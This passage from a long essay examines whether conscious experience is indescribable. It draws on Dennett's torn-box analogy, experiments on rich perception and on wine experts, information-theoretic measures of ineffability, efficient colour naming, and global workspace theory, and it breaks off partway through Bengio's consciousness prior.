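Most of these experiments allow only a few answers, such as "same" or "different", and so might underestimate what people see. In *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance*, Qianchen, Gallagher and Tsuchiya (2022) introduced a "massive report paradigm" to address this problem. Fifteen participants saw a photograph for 133 milliseconds, followed by scrambled images. They then saw 20 or 21 small patches, one at a time, and rated how confident they were that each had or had not been part of the photograph. Most patches came from unrelated photographs.

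The researchers' performance score was in effect the probability that a person rates a random patch from the photograph higher than a random patch from elsewhere. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Participants scored 0.82, and an online experiment with 240 people gave the same main pattern. People recognised fewer of the genuine patches towards the edges of the picture but were equally good at rejecting false ones there.

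Gist could account for much of this success, since anyone who noticed only that the picture showed a girl listening to music could reject a patch of beach. The photographs therefore also came in pairs. In one pair, the girl wore headphones in the first version and doughnuts in the second. Participants had to tell the object they had seen from the one in the other version. Their score fell to 0.62 after ordinary pictures and 0.55 after odd ones. If they had taken in only the gist, they should have scored below 0.5 on the odd pictures, because they would have accepted the headphones that fitted the scene and rejected the doughnuts they had seen. So they saw something beyond the gist, but apparently not much. For 53 of the 80 pairs, the ratings for the two objects did not differ reliably in either version, although only a few people had rated each one.

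These participants only had to recognise details, not describe them. Hirschhorn and Mudrik tested a verbal method, in which participants see a picture for 67 milliseconds and then type five words about it. A word scores highly if several people use it for that picture and few use it for other pictures. The researchers who devised this score found high values even after such brief glances and concluded that people consciously see many details, including small objects.

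Hirschhorn and Mudrik reasoned that the scores should fall if the pictures contained less to see. They showed some participants the original pictures, others blurred versions, and others black-and-white versions, with about 200 people in each group. They then repeated all three experiments with a preregistered plan. Neither blurring the pictures nor removing the colour lowered the scores. The scores were also related to how common the words are in English. They had risen with participants' confidence in the original study, but did not in any of these six experiments. Many participants also listed things that were not in the picture, some of which fitted its gist. Hirschhorn and Mudrik conclude that the scores may reflect gist and habits of vocabulary better than they reflect the richness of perception.

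Their result fits well with the idea that words lose detail. A sharp colour photograph of a harbour and a blurred one may both prompt "boats", "water" and "harbour", though they look quite different. But five typed words can carry very little information, and people with more time could have added "blurred".

### If the richness is real, and if it only seems so

If Block is right, experience contains details that never reach working memory, so the first loss of information occurs between the two. The experiments reveal only a modest loss. Sperling's viewers left out about 20 of the bits available to them when they tried to report everything. Landman's rectangles were either horizontal or vertical, so the two or three extra rectangles amount to two or three bits. The unreported details were also easy to describe. If the tone had picked out the row of a missing letter, viewers could simply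 have called it "F". Overflow would therefore keep the whole array from fitting in working memory, but people could still put any one letter into words. It could explain why nobody can describe everything in a street scene, but not why a patch of red seems indescribable even when someone is attending to it and knows its name.

If Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher are right, most of the detail is lost before we experience it. There is then less for a report to leave out, because the conditional entropy H(X|Y) can never exceed H(X), the richness of the experience itself. Loss accounts would also have to explain why people mistakenly feel that they are leaving out details they never experienced. Perhaps people feel this because they can get those details whenever they look for them. Ji and colleagues suggest that the brain could estimate how much its reports leave out, but on this view the estimate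 would partly reflect what people could learn by looking again.

However, loss accounts don't depend on overflow. Miller's listeners heard only one tone at a time and still could not identify most of the tones they could tell apart. Gist can also be hard to put into words. For example, a gardener may see at a glance that two hedges differ in texture but be unable to describe the difference.

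## Is experience indescribable only in practice?

The gardener who can't say how two hedges differ may still learn to. A botanist could point out that one hedge has smaller leaves, set closer together, and the gardener might recognise this as exactly what she had seen. In *Quining Qualia*, Daniel Dennett (1988) argues that all ineffability is of this kind, and that experiences have properties that are very hard to describe but none that are impossible to describe. "Quining" is a joke verb, made from the name of the philosopher W. V. Quine, that means resolutely denying the existence of something real. Dennett accepts that people have conscious experiences and that coffee tastes a particular way to them, but he denies that these experiences have properties that are special in the ways philosophers have supposed qualia to be. In *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Consciousness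 Explained*, he defended the same view against an imaginary critic called Otto.

### What Dennett keeps

Dennett finds four properties in the traditional idea of qualia. He weakens three of them and drops the other.

| Traditional claim | What Dennett accepts |
|---|---|
| Ineffable: nobody can tell another person exactly how something looks or tastes | Practically ineffable: an exact description would be too intricate to give |
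| Intrinsic: the quality belongs to the experience in itself, and has no parts to describe | Only relational properties, such as an inner state's power to make a person think "I've tasted this before" |
| Private: no outside test can compare one person's quality with another's | Idiosyncratic: people respond differently, and ordinary tests can show how |
| Directly apprehensible: people know their own qualia simply by having them | Some authority about one's own states, better than guessing but fallible |

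The chemical phenol-thio-urea illustrates why Dennett drops "intrinsic". It tastes bitter to about a quarter of people and of nothing to the rest, so its bitterness depends on the taster as well as the chemical. Dennett sees no need to add that the real, intrinsic bitterness is inside the taster's head. Similarly, we can explain money's value by how people are disposed to treat it, without finding anything valuable in itself.

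He casts doubt on direct apprehension by imagining that you wake up to find the grass red and the sky yellow. Surgeons may have crossed the nerves from your eyes, so that colours now look different. Or they may have altered only the links to your memory, so that colours look as they always did but you misremember how they used to look. Both operations would astonish you equally, and you couldn't tell by introspection which one you had undergone. A defender of qualia can reply that you still know how the grass looks now, and that only the comparison with yesterday depends on memory. But then you don't know directly even whether coffee tastes the same to you as it did last week.

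### The torn box

Dennett's explanation of ineffability begins with a trick used by Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for spying on its atomic bomb project. The Rosenbergs tore a cardboard Jell-O box in two and gave one piece to each of two contacts. When the contacts met, they could identify each other by checking whether the torn edges lined up.

The trick works because a tear is so irregular that a matching piece is almost impossible to forge. If the Rosenbergs had cut the box with a razor and ruler, anyone could have cut a matching edge. Dennett uses M for the shape an edge must have to fit the first piece. The first piece is a detector of M, since a scrap of cardboard either fits it or doesn't.

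Suppose someone asks the contact what shape M is. "Jagged, with a notch near the top" is true of countless tears. A description that singled out M would have to follow every bend of the edge, and a forger could use it to reproduce the shape. The only short answer is to hold up the first piece and say that M is whatever shape fits this.

M is the shape of a piece of cardboard, and it is neither private nor intrinsic. Anyone could measure it with enough patience, and the other piece detects it just by fitting. Dennett thinks that people are in the contact's position with colours and smells. When Otto tries to say what property he calls pink, he can only say "It's this!", and he thinks he is pointing at a quality inside him. Dennett compares this to holding up one half of the box because, on his account, Otto has picked out only his own way of responding to certain surfaces.

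Colours fit the analogy. Surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look the same red, and no simple physical property belongs to all and only red surfaces. Dennett credits the philosopher Kathleen Akins with the explanation that colours and colour vision evolved together, like the two torn edges. Plants with conspicuous ripe fruit attracted animals that spread their seeds, and animals that could spot the fruit ate better. Nothing in this process favoured eyes that respond to properties that are simple to define. The analogy still applies to focal red, because naming a property doesn't enable anyone to say what it is.

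A new sound can also be ineffable in practice because a listener can detect it before he knows exactly what he is detecting. Dennett imagines reading in a bird book that the osprey's cry is a series of short, sharp whistles that sounds annoyed. The description rules out many birds but still fits a wide range of sounds that he could tell apart. When he hears an osprey, he learns which of these sounds it makes, in more detail than the book could give him. But he still doesn't know whether a cry half an octave higher would also be an osprey's, or which slightly different sounds would seem identical to him.

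### Why faster speech would not help

The difficulty with M is that the contact has no record of the tear's shape, and talking faster wouldn't give him one. Suppose we recorded how far the tear is from a straight line at 100 points, with 16 equally likely distances at each point. The record would contain 100 × 4 = 400 bits, compared with perhaps 4 bits for the position of a razor cut. At the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues estimated for speech, the contact could read it out in about ten seconds. But when he uses his piece as a detector, he learns only whether another piece fits, which is one bit at most. He needs a ruler to measure the shape.

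If he reports "it fits" to someone who has seen neither piece, the listener remains uncertain about all 400 bits of the shape. By Ji and colleagues' measure, M would be highly ineffable, just as it would be if a narrow channel had lost the detail. But on a bottleneck account the detail is present at one stage and lost before the next, whereas on Dennett's account the person responds to the detail as a whole and never has it in a form they could read out.

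This also explains why a quality might seem simple when the property behind it is complicated. Dennett suggests that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be a single zero or one somewhere in the brain. People can tell such states apart but can't say how, and he thinks they mistake this inability for the discovery of a quality without parts.

### Hearing the parts of a guitar note

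If Dennett is right, training should sometimes make an indescribable experience describable. His example is the lowest string of a guitar. When the open string is plucked, many people hear a single sound that they can only call guitarish. Plucking it again while lightly touching its midpoint, above the twelfth fret, produces a purer note an octave higher. When the open string is plucked a third time, most of the sound is the same, but the higher note is now audible within it, and a listener can describe the two as easily as the notes of a chord.

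The higher note was there the first time. The pattern of such overtones enables a listener to recognise a guitar rather than a lute. Dennett concludes that the sound seemed to have no parts only because the listener hadn't yet learned to pick them out. He accepts that everyone has some limit at any given time, but thinks it is a mistake to infer that anything beyond it is absolutely indescribable.

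Dennett's opponent can accept the example without accepting the conclusion. Even if training can shift every particular limit on what we can describe, some part of experience might remain indescribable. Once the listener has picked out the overtone, it may itself sound simple. And the third pluck sounds different from the first, so perhaps she has described a new experience, not the old one. Dennett would reply that she is responding to the same complex sound throughout, but this will satisfy only someone who already doubts that the first experience had a quality of its own.

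### What wine and coffee experts can say

Studying professional tasters is a natural way to test how much training helps people describe experience. Croijmans and Majid (2016), in *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, asked 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices, nearly all native Dutch speakers, to describe five red wines and five coffees as precisely as possible. They measured agreement between descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same index as Majid's study of the Jahai.

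Wine experts agreed with each other somewhat more about wine. Their first answers about its flavour had an agreement score of 0.09, compared with 0.05 for novices and 0.04 for coffee experts. They scored 0.09 on its smell, and novices scored 0.03. These scores are low, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers included everything people said after their first answer. Coffee experts didn't agree more than novices in their first answers about coffee. They scored 0.03 on its flavour, well below the wine experts' 0.09. Neither kind of expert was better than novices at identifying ten everyday smells, such as lemon and cinnamon.

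This result doesn't necessarily count against Dennett, because people can agree without describing anything well. The wine experts and novices agreed about coffee largely because they called all five coffees bitter or sour. Identifying one of five coffees takes about 2.3 bits of information, and a word that applies to all five provides none of it. The coffee experts agreed less, but they gave each coffee a distinct profile. For example, they described a Brazilian coffee as sweet, chocolatey and balanced without knowing what it was, and an independent expert who did know gave a largely matching description. For wine, the wine experts were the ones who described all five in much the same way, mentioning fruit and tannins.

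A better test is whether someone else can use a description to pick out the right drink. Croijmans and Majid did not run such a test, but they cite earlier studies in which people matched wines to experts' descriptions more successfully than to novices'. In one of these, by Harry Lawless (1984), most of the experts' terms were each used by only one person, so a description can apparently identify a wine even if other experts would have chosen different words.

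Croijmans and Majid suspect that the wine experts benefited from how much people talk about wine. A Dutch web search found about 77,000 pages with wine tasting notes but only 10,000 with coffee tasting notes. They conclude that people need practice in putting tastes into words as well as a lot of tasting. The guitar example may depend on such practice too, since the listener needs to know the word "octave" as well as be able to hear one. But their study compared groups rather than following people through training, so it can't rule out that people who were already good with flavours chose the trade. The experts' descriptions are also imprecise. One expert called a coffee fruity and acidic with hints of caramel, honey and citrus, which narrows the possibilities, as the bird book does, but must fit many other coffees.

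### Why pink should look like this

Otto's more basic complaint is that Dennett hasn't said why pink should look like *this*, though the box might explain why Otto can't describe it. A piece of cardboard presumably feels nothing when it detects a shape.

Dennett answers that "this" refers to everything that pink sets off in Otto, including his associations, likes and dislikes, and readiness to make certain judgments. Otto wants to set all these aside and consider the look of pink alone, which Dennett calls the big mistake. An inner quality wouldn't explain Otto's reactions anyway. Saying that snakes make people uneasy because they produce a feeling of snake-yuckiness only renames the unease. We learn more from an explanation that mentions inherited biases, adrenaline and learned associations with danger.

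Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, tries to explain why the quality seems to be there at all. When we see a baby, we expect to feel an urge to cuddle it. When we do, we take this as confirmation that the baby has a property, cuteness. Dennett thinks colours seem to be simple properties for similar reasons.

Otto can accept all this and still ask whether a complete list of his reactions would include how pink looks. The box shows that people could be unable to describe what they detect, and could seem to be pointing at something inside themselves, even if they had no qualia, but it doesn't show that they have none. Dennett says he can't prove this and can only remove the reasons for believing in qualia. His account of ineffability therefore doesn't depend on his illusionism. Someone who believes in qualia could agree that colours are hard to describe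 because the properties we detect are so intricate.

### What the best description leaves out

Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, objects that even the most thorough verbal report is very different from having the experience, as anyone who has tried to describe a dream knows. Dennett offers an answer with an example from music. In 1725 churchgoers in Leipzig heard new cantatas by Bach that were built on hymn tunes they had known all their lives. Modern listeners lack those associations and have others that interfere. If someone discovered a lost cantata whose theme began like "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer", nobody who knew the song could hear the music as the Leipzigers would have. Yet we could list what they knew and felt that we don't, and what we know and feel that they didn't. Dennett thinks we could then describe their experience accurately, with no mystery left, even though we couldn't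 have it without rebuilding our own habits and associations. He grants that hearing a report is different from having the experience, but denies that the report must leave out some indescribable fact.

Hirstein would bypass words by surgically connecting the perceptual areas of one person's brain to the frontal areas of another's. Dennett had already imagined a cable that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. The receiver reports that the sky is yellow, then reports that it is blue after a technician reverses the plug. The technician can decide which orientation is correct only by making the two people's reports match, so the cable adds no independent evidence that they see the same colour. It would still give the receiver an experience, which a description doesn't do.

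Dennett thinks that a complete enough description could do almost as much. He imagines an impostor who presents the Rosenbergs with a perfect copy of the torn piece. They protest that this is impossible, and he replies that it was "just difficult", because he had all the information he needed. Dennett thinks Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, is in the same position. He argues that if her captors handed her a blue banana as her first coloured object, she would spot the trick, because she would already have worked out how blue would affect her.

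But the impostor also had to make the copy before he had anything that would fit the other piece. Mary might likewise identify blue by its effects on her without having known how it would look. Dennett can count the remaining step, putting her brain into the right state, as another practical difficulty. By Jakab's test, however, understanding a description has to be enough to provide the experience. Even a complete description of the torn edge fails a similar test, because understanding it doesn't produce a piece of cardboard that fits.

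## Does lossy compression explain why words fall short?

A person looking at the sea may take in its exact shade, then lose most of the detail in turning it into a thought or a word. This would be lossy compression, an encoding that discards detail, so nobody can recover the original exactly. Phones do this when they shrink a photograph before sending it. Dennett's contact differs because he never has the shape of the tear in a form he could read out.

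### From sensation to belief

In *Sensation and Perception*, the philosopher Dretske (1981) describes the step from seeing something to having a belief about it as a conversion from analog to digital form. By his definition, the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form because it carries no more specific information about the cup. A photograph carries the same information in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's size, shape and colour. This differs from the usual meaning of the terms, in which an analog signal varies continuously, like the mercury in a thermometer, and a digital signal has separate states, like a warning light.

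A sentence that expressed everything in the photograph would be enormously complex, so people normally describe a picture by stating something less specific that it also conveys. But a short signal can carry a lot of information. Dretske imagines a buzzer that sounds when, and only when, a scene exactly like the one in the picture occurs. The buzz would carry as much information as the picture, but the buzzer would stay silent if someone moved the cup slightly. A useful word has to apply to many scenes, so it can't convey which one the speaker saw.

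Dretske illustrates this with a device that tells novice drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers any of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and so carries about 6.64 bits. A converter then plays one of four tones. At 43 mph it plays the third, which covers speeds from 25 to 49. This tone narrows 100 possibilities to 25, so it conveys 2 bits and loses the other 4.64. Averaged over all speeds, the tones convey about 1.7 bits and lose about 4.9. The loss helps the driver, because 32 and 43 mph call for the same gear. Dretske argues that a system must discard some differences to classify anything.

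He thinks sensory experience is like the speedometer and belief is like the tone. He was trying to explain knowledge, but his account extends easily to ineffability. If people put into words what they believe about a scene, their words come from a version of it that has already lost most of the detail.

Learning can change the conversion, however. A sharp-eyed child may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, yet only the teacher recognises it as a daffodil. According to Dretske, the child needs a new way of coding the information she already receives. She can learn the concept of a daffodil, whereas the gear-change device can't learn to play a special tone between 30 and 35 mph. Dennett's guitar listener does something similar when she learns to pick out an overtone.

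### Ineffability in bits

Conditional entropy, which Ji and colleagues use to measure ineffability, puts a number on this kind of loss. If an experience S has richness H(S), its ineffability to a message M is

H(S|M) = H(S) − I(S;M)

Suppose a person can see 64 equally likely shades and has four colour words that cover 16 shades each. The richness is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. A colour word narrows the possibilities to 16, so it conveys 2 bits and loses 4. If she also has four modifiers, such as "pale" and "deep", and each picks out four of the 16 shades a colour word covers, adding one recovers 2 of the lost bits.

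| Report | Shades left open | Bits conveyed | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 64 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour word | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Colour word and modifier | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A separate name for each shade | 1 | 6 | 0 |

These figures depend on how often the shades occur. If she saw one shade half the time and the other 63 equally often the rest of the time, the richness would fall from 6 bits to about 4, although none of the shades would look any different. Entropy therefore measures a range of possible experiences, not any single one.

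For single experiences, Ji and colleagues prefer Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then stops. A string of a thousand zeros needs only a short program, but a random string of a thousand zeros and ones usually needs a program about as long as itself. The ineffability of an experience is the length of the shortest program that reconstructs it from the message. This measure doesn't require a listener to know how probable the speaker's various experiences are.

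Nobody has calculated either quantity for a human experience. Ji and colleagues argue that the loss must be large, because a text in an alphabet of 256 characters carries at most 8 bits per character, while the state of a brain depends on up to about 100 billion neurons. "Saw a fat cat" has 13 characters, including spaces, so it carries at most 104 bits. This comparison shows that a sentence can't specify a whole brain state, but it is weaker evidence that much of an experience is lost, since their own model allows an experience to contain much less information than the brain activity that determines it.

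### Why colour words are so coarse

With more than four words for the 64 shades, a speaker could be more precise, but each message would need more bits. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies this trade-off. The rate is the number of bits a message carries, and the distortion is how far the listener's reconstruction is from the original. Suppose the 64 shades form a row from light to dark, and the listener guesses a shade near the middle of the range that a word covers. Her guess is off by at most eight shades with four words, four shades with eight words, and two shades with sixteen words. Each extra bit halves the largest error but doubles the number of words to learn.

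The information bottleneck is a version of this theory that measures accuracy by how much the message tells the listener about the thing itself. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used it to test whether languages compress colours efficiently. In their model, a speaker who sees a colour chip has a slightly blurred idea of its colour, which the researchers represent as a cloud of probability centred on the chip. She chooses a word, and an ideal listener works out which colours she probably has in mind. The complexity of a vocabulary is the information that words carry about the speaker's idea, and its accuracy is the information that they carry about the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

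I(idea; word) − β × I(word; colour)

where β is the value of accuracy relative to simplicity. A language with one word for every colour has no complexity and no accuracy. A language with a separate word for each chip has as much of both as possible. Between these extremes, the model gives the highest accuracy that a vocabulary of any given complexity could achieve.

Zaslavsky's team compared this limit with English and with the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies named 330 colour chips. All the languages came close to the limit. To test whether any sensible way of dividing up colours would do as well, the researchers made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting all its colour categories around the range of hues. Of the real languages, 93% had a better trade-off than all their variants. The best-fitting values of β were only slightly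 above 1, so these vocabularies stop growing at about the point where extra complexity starts to bring diminishing returns.

The model also explains why speakers disagree about some colours. The most efficient lossy code has gradual boundaries between colour categories, so speakers name the colours near them inconsistently. An earlier model by Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay predicts sharp boundaries. Compared with that model, the information bottleneck reduced the languages' measured distance from optimal efficiency by 74% and fitted the full pattern of names 61% better. It was not substantially better at predicting the most common name for each colour chip.

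One weakness is that the researchers used the naming data itself to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. To guard against circularity, they tested the estimate on languages they had not used to make it. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced the main result and interpreted the languages' position near the limit as a preference for simple systems. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found the same pattern in networks that had to communicate in discrete symbols, so human biology may not be necessary for it.

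If the 330 chips were equally likely, identifying one would take about 8.4 bits. The eleven basic English colour terms convey at most 3.5 bits, so they lose at least 4.9. Efficient compression explains well why speakers tolerate this loss. But accuracy in the model means helping a listener identify a colour, and the model represents each colour only as a position in a three-dimensional space. The model explains why "blue" covers many shades, but not why a description of blue doesn't give a blind listener the experience.

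### Cameras and the weather

In the formula H(S|M), S can be any variable, not only an experience. A security camera may record a street in millions of pixels while its software stores only the note "person at door". By this measure, the recording is highly ineffable relative to the note. The speed of Dretske's car is likewise ineffable relative to the tones. An experience is completely ineffable relative to the price of tin, because H(S|M) reaches its maximum, H(S), when M carries no information about S.

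Ji and colleagues can reply that they start with states they take to be conscious and ask why people can't fully describe them. They don't offer information loss as a test for consciousness. A theory of pumping can apply to both hearts and bicycle pumps without implying that bicycle pumps are alive. The measure's wide application even helps their case against dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. A description of the weather also leaves out most of the detail, and the weather is physical, so the loss of detail in describing an experience is no evidence that the experience isn't physical.

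But if weather and experience are ineffable in the same sense, that sense can't capture everything that puzzles people about experience. When the word "showers" leaves out where the rain fell, a meteorologist can consult a rain gauge, and nobody finds the rain mysterious. A defender of the measure therefore has to explain why the same kind of loss seems so different for experience.

### Noticing the loss

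The gear-change device discards almost five bits without detecting the loss. Likewise, a person whose thoughts contained only the word "blue" might lose the exact shade and feel that she had described the color completely.

Ji and colleagues propose that the brain estimates its own information losses, and the example of the 64 shades shows how little it would need to know to do this. A speaker who knows that "blue" covers 16 shades can work out that the word leaves 4 bits open, even if she has forgotten which of the 16 she saw. In their attractor model, where brain activity settles into one of a limited number of stable states, the final state could include an estimate of how many other states would have led to it. This would be useful in conversation, because a speaker who can anticipate her listener's uncertainty can add detail.

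They apply the same idea to Sperling's experiment with arrays of letters. Viewers may have had three things in working memory: the letters in the row he asked for, a summary of the whole array, and an estimate of how much the summary left out. The viewers could then truthfully report that the array had contained more letters than they could name, whether or not they had been conscious of the others.

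This shows how a brain could register its own losses, but not that human brains do. It also explains a weaker feeling than the one philosophers discuss. A driver who knows how the device works and hears the third tone knows her speed could be anything from 25 to 49 mph. She may want a more exact figure, but she doesn't think her speed is beyond description. But people who call the look of red ineffable often feel that no further detail would help.

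### Letting the speaker continue

In the example, a colour word loses 4 bits only because the speaker stops after one word. A modifier cuts the loss to 2 bits, and a second modifier could remove it. People can also add comparisons and measurements.

Ji and colleagues conclude that experiences are "describable in principle", even to a listener about whom we assume nothing, because the shortest program that reconstructs an experience may be long but is finite. Like Dennett, they treat ineffability as a practical matter. However, the finite length partly reflects an assumption of their model, which rounds every quantity to a limited number of digits because Kolmogorov complexity applies to strings of bits. If experience varied continuously, an exact description might never end, though the digits lost to rounding would presumably make no difference to how anything looks.

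Forgetting also limits what the speaker can convey. If she remembers only that the shade was one of four particular shades, nothing she says from memory can reduce the loss below 2 bits, though she could look at the sample again.

Words can also fall short because of the listener. If Alice describes an experience to Bob, he needs to know what her words mean to her. Ji and colleagues prove that, on average, the ineffability of her experience to him is at most the sum of two quantities, plus a constant. The first is the uncertainty her message would leave if he knew how her brain worked. The second is the length of the shortest program that would turn an exact specification of how his brain works into one of hers. If Bob has been blind from birth, this program may be very long, which would raise the limit. A high limit fits the fact that red is ineffable to him but doesn't prove it, because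 the actual ineffability could be far below the limit.

The proof also concerns specifications of brain states, and Bob could have a complete specification of Alice's state without seeing red. Ji and colleagues recognise this when they discuss Mary in her black-and-white room. Knowing how a brain should respond to red doesn't make her own brain able to respond that way, so they favour the view that she gains a new ability when she leaves. This is a plausible physicalist explanation, but it no longer relies on compression, since Mary's books may have lost no information.

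### Too little structure

The look of a plain red wall may seem as ineffable as the look of a street market, or more so. If compression were the whole explanation, the market should seem much more ineffable.

Ji and colleagues could reply that the experience of the wall is richer than it seems. They point out that people describe red as warm and aggressive, and they count such associations as part of the experience. But people can list many of these associations and still seem to leave out the look of red, which is what they had trouble describing.

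Jakab takes the opposite view and attributes ineffability to a lack of structure. According to Metzinger and Walde, he holds that a simple sensory state indicates that something is present without representing how it is made up, much as a smoke alarm signals smoke but not where the smoke is or what is burning. Language expresses structure, so such a state contains nothing for a description to convey.

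Jakab gives two conditions for an experience to have parts. A person must be able to pick out the parts by introspection and to experience each one without the rest. Orange meets both conditions, because people can notice red and yellow in it and can see either colour separately. Red has a hue, a brightness and a saturation, but it fails the second condition because nobody can see a hue without any brightness. Jakab counts red, yellow, green, blue, black and white as the elementary colours. Describing pure red as unmixed does not distinguish it from pure green, which is also unmixed.

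The instruction "imagine a blue triangle" works only if the listener already associates "blue" and "triangle" with the right experiences and her visual system has had enough practice. Someone born blind who has just gained sight can't yet imagine shapes, whatever words she knows. On this account, a speaker can describe a complicated scene by combining parts the listener knows, but can't describe the simplest parts to someone who has never experienced them.

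Jakab and Ji's team are therefore partly answering different questions. The market can be more ineffable than the wall by the entropy measure but less ineffable by Jakab's test of whether a description could produce the experience.

Metzinger and Walde agree with Jakab that no description can give someone a new elementary experience, but they doubt that lack of structure is the reason. If red and yellow had parts, those parts would either be simple, and so ineffable for the same reason, or have further parts that raised the same problem. A full description would remain impossible however far the division went, so they conclude that adding structure can't remove ineffability. Jakab could accept this regress as support for his view. A description of orange works only for a listener who knows red and yellow, and any further description would likewise depend on parts the listener already knew.

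Their second objection is that no colour can be experienced by itself. Psychologists test this with a Ganzfeld, a uniform field of light that fills a person's view. A coloured Ganzfeld, such as a red one, usually stops looking coloured within three to six minutes. In work by the psychologist Walter Cohen, 80% of reports after three minutes described a field with no colour. His observers compared what they saw to fog, milk and "being in a lemon pie", and five of 16 said that they stopped seeing anything. Metzinger and Walde infer that colours are aspects of a larger visual experience and could not exist without it. This undermines the strict version of Jakab's second condition. But a weaker version may be enough for him, since people can see a red patch on a grey background without seeing any yellow, and the Ganzfeld doesn't reveal any parts of red that a speaker could describe.

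Metzinger and Walde add that what counts as simple depends on what the mind is doing. They use Raffman's memory constraint to argue that thousands of shades are simple for attention, but only pure red, yellow, green and blue are simple for thought, because these are the only exact shades that people can reliably recognise again. This arrangement may be efficient, since our ancestors needed fine distinctions when comparing ripe and rotten fruit side by side, but storing every shade would have been wasteful. Compression explains why words fall short for shades that people can't recognise again, but it explains much less about pure red.

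## What do theories of a bottleneck in conscious access add?

Compression explains why a word like "blue" covers many shades, but not why people can think and talk about only a few things at a time. Some theories of consciousness attribute this limit to a central bottleneck that helps the brain's many parts work together. If they are right, the ineffability of experience is partly a side effect of how the brain coordinates its parts.

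### Why a mind might need a narrow stage

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, illustrate the idea with driving. One specialist process tracks the lane markings, another controls the steering, and others monitor for loud sounds or hazards. They can mostly work independently, but if a child runs into the road, the process that detects the child must be able to override all the others.

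Linking 1,000 specialists directly to one another would take 999,000 one-way links, and each new specialist would have to learn to communicate with all the existing ones. A shared noticeboard needs only one line in and one line out for each specialist, or 2,000 in all. But if all the specialists wrote on it at once, the warning about the child would get lost among reports about the radio. So they have to compete for a small space, and all of them read the message that wins.

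### From competition to report

The psychologist Bernard Baars made this arrangement a theory of consciousness in 1988, calling the noticeboard a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed how a brain might implement it. Many networks process information unconsciously and in parallel. Attention amplifies the activity that represents one piece of information. If the amplified activity lasts long enough, it recruits neurons with long-distance connections into a single coherent state across the brain. Workspace theorists call this sudden change ignition, and many of them model the coherent state as an attractor. The long-distance connections then make the information available for memory, evaluation and deliberate action, including speech. Dehaene and Naccache think we experience this availability as being conscious of something.

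In 2004 Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene tested whether entry to the workspace is sudden. They used the attentional blink, in which people who are looking for two targets in a rapid stream often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Participants used a continuous scale to rate how visible the second target, a word, had been, but their ratings were all-or-none. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it, or did not detect it at all. This fits a competition in which a losing stimulus gets no access to the workspace. However, the ratings are reports, so they can't rule out a brief experience that didn't affect the rating.

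### What the frontal lobes carried

Dehaene and other workspace theorists place much of the workspace in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction alongside those of integrated information theory. Proponents of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, shown in different orientations for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

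Workspace theory passed part of the test. A computer could use signals from electrodes in prefrontal cortex to tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, whether or not they mattered to the participant's task. Guessing would give 50%, and electrodes at the back of the brain gave over 95%. But the theory also predicted a second ignition when the picture disappeared, because the person then becomes conscious of a blank screen. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of responses to both events, although many responded when the picture appeared. Integrated information theory also failed a test, because areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised for as long as people saw the picture.

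The most interesting result for ineffability is that the prefrontal recordings contained no detectable information about which particular face or object a person was seeing, and almost none about which way a face was turned. The magnetic recordings identified the direction of the face with 35% accuracy, when guessing would give 33%, and even that small excess may have leaked in from other areas. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract categories. If it did, the category "face" would reach the workspace but the exact look of the face would not, much as Raffman's listeners retain "B flat" but lose the nuance.

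I doubt that the result shows this. People can easily say that a face was turned to the left, and in some blocks participants had to press a button when they saw one particular face. People can therefore report both kinds of detail. Either prefrontal cortex contributes little to these reports, or it carries the details in a form that these methods missed, since the study did not record from single neurons. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing...'*, a reply defending workspace theory, stresses the predictions that succeeded, including ignition after the picture appeared. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of both theories in monkeys and mice.

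### Bengio's consciousness prior

In machine learning, a prior is an assumption a learner starts with, which makes some solutions easier to find than others. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio turns the workspace into such an assumption. He wanted machines to learn the kind of concepts people talk about, and he explicitly set qualia aside.

In his model, an agent receives an observation *x* at each moment *t* and combines it with what it has already computed to form a very large state *h*, which Bengio calls unconscious:

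hₜ = F(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

An attention mechanism then selects a few elements of *h* to form a small conscious state *c*:

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The selection depends on the previous conscious state and on memory *m*. It also depends on random noise *z*, so that the agent can explore different thoughts about the same situation. The agent may store *c* in memory, and another network turns it into words *u*:

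uₜ = U(cₜ, uₜ₋₁)

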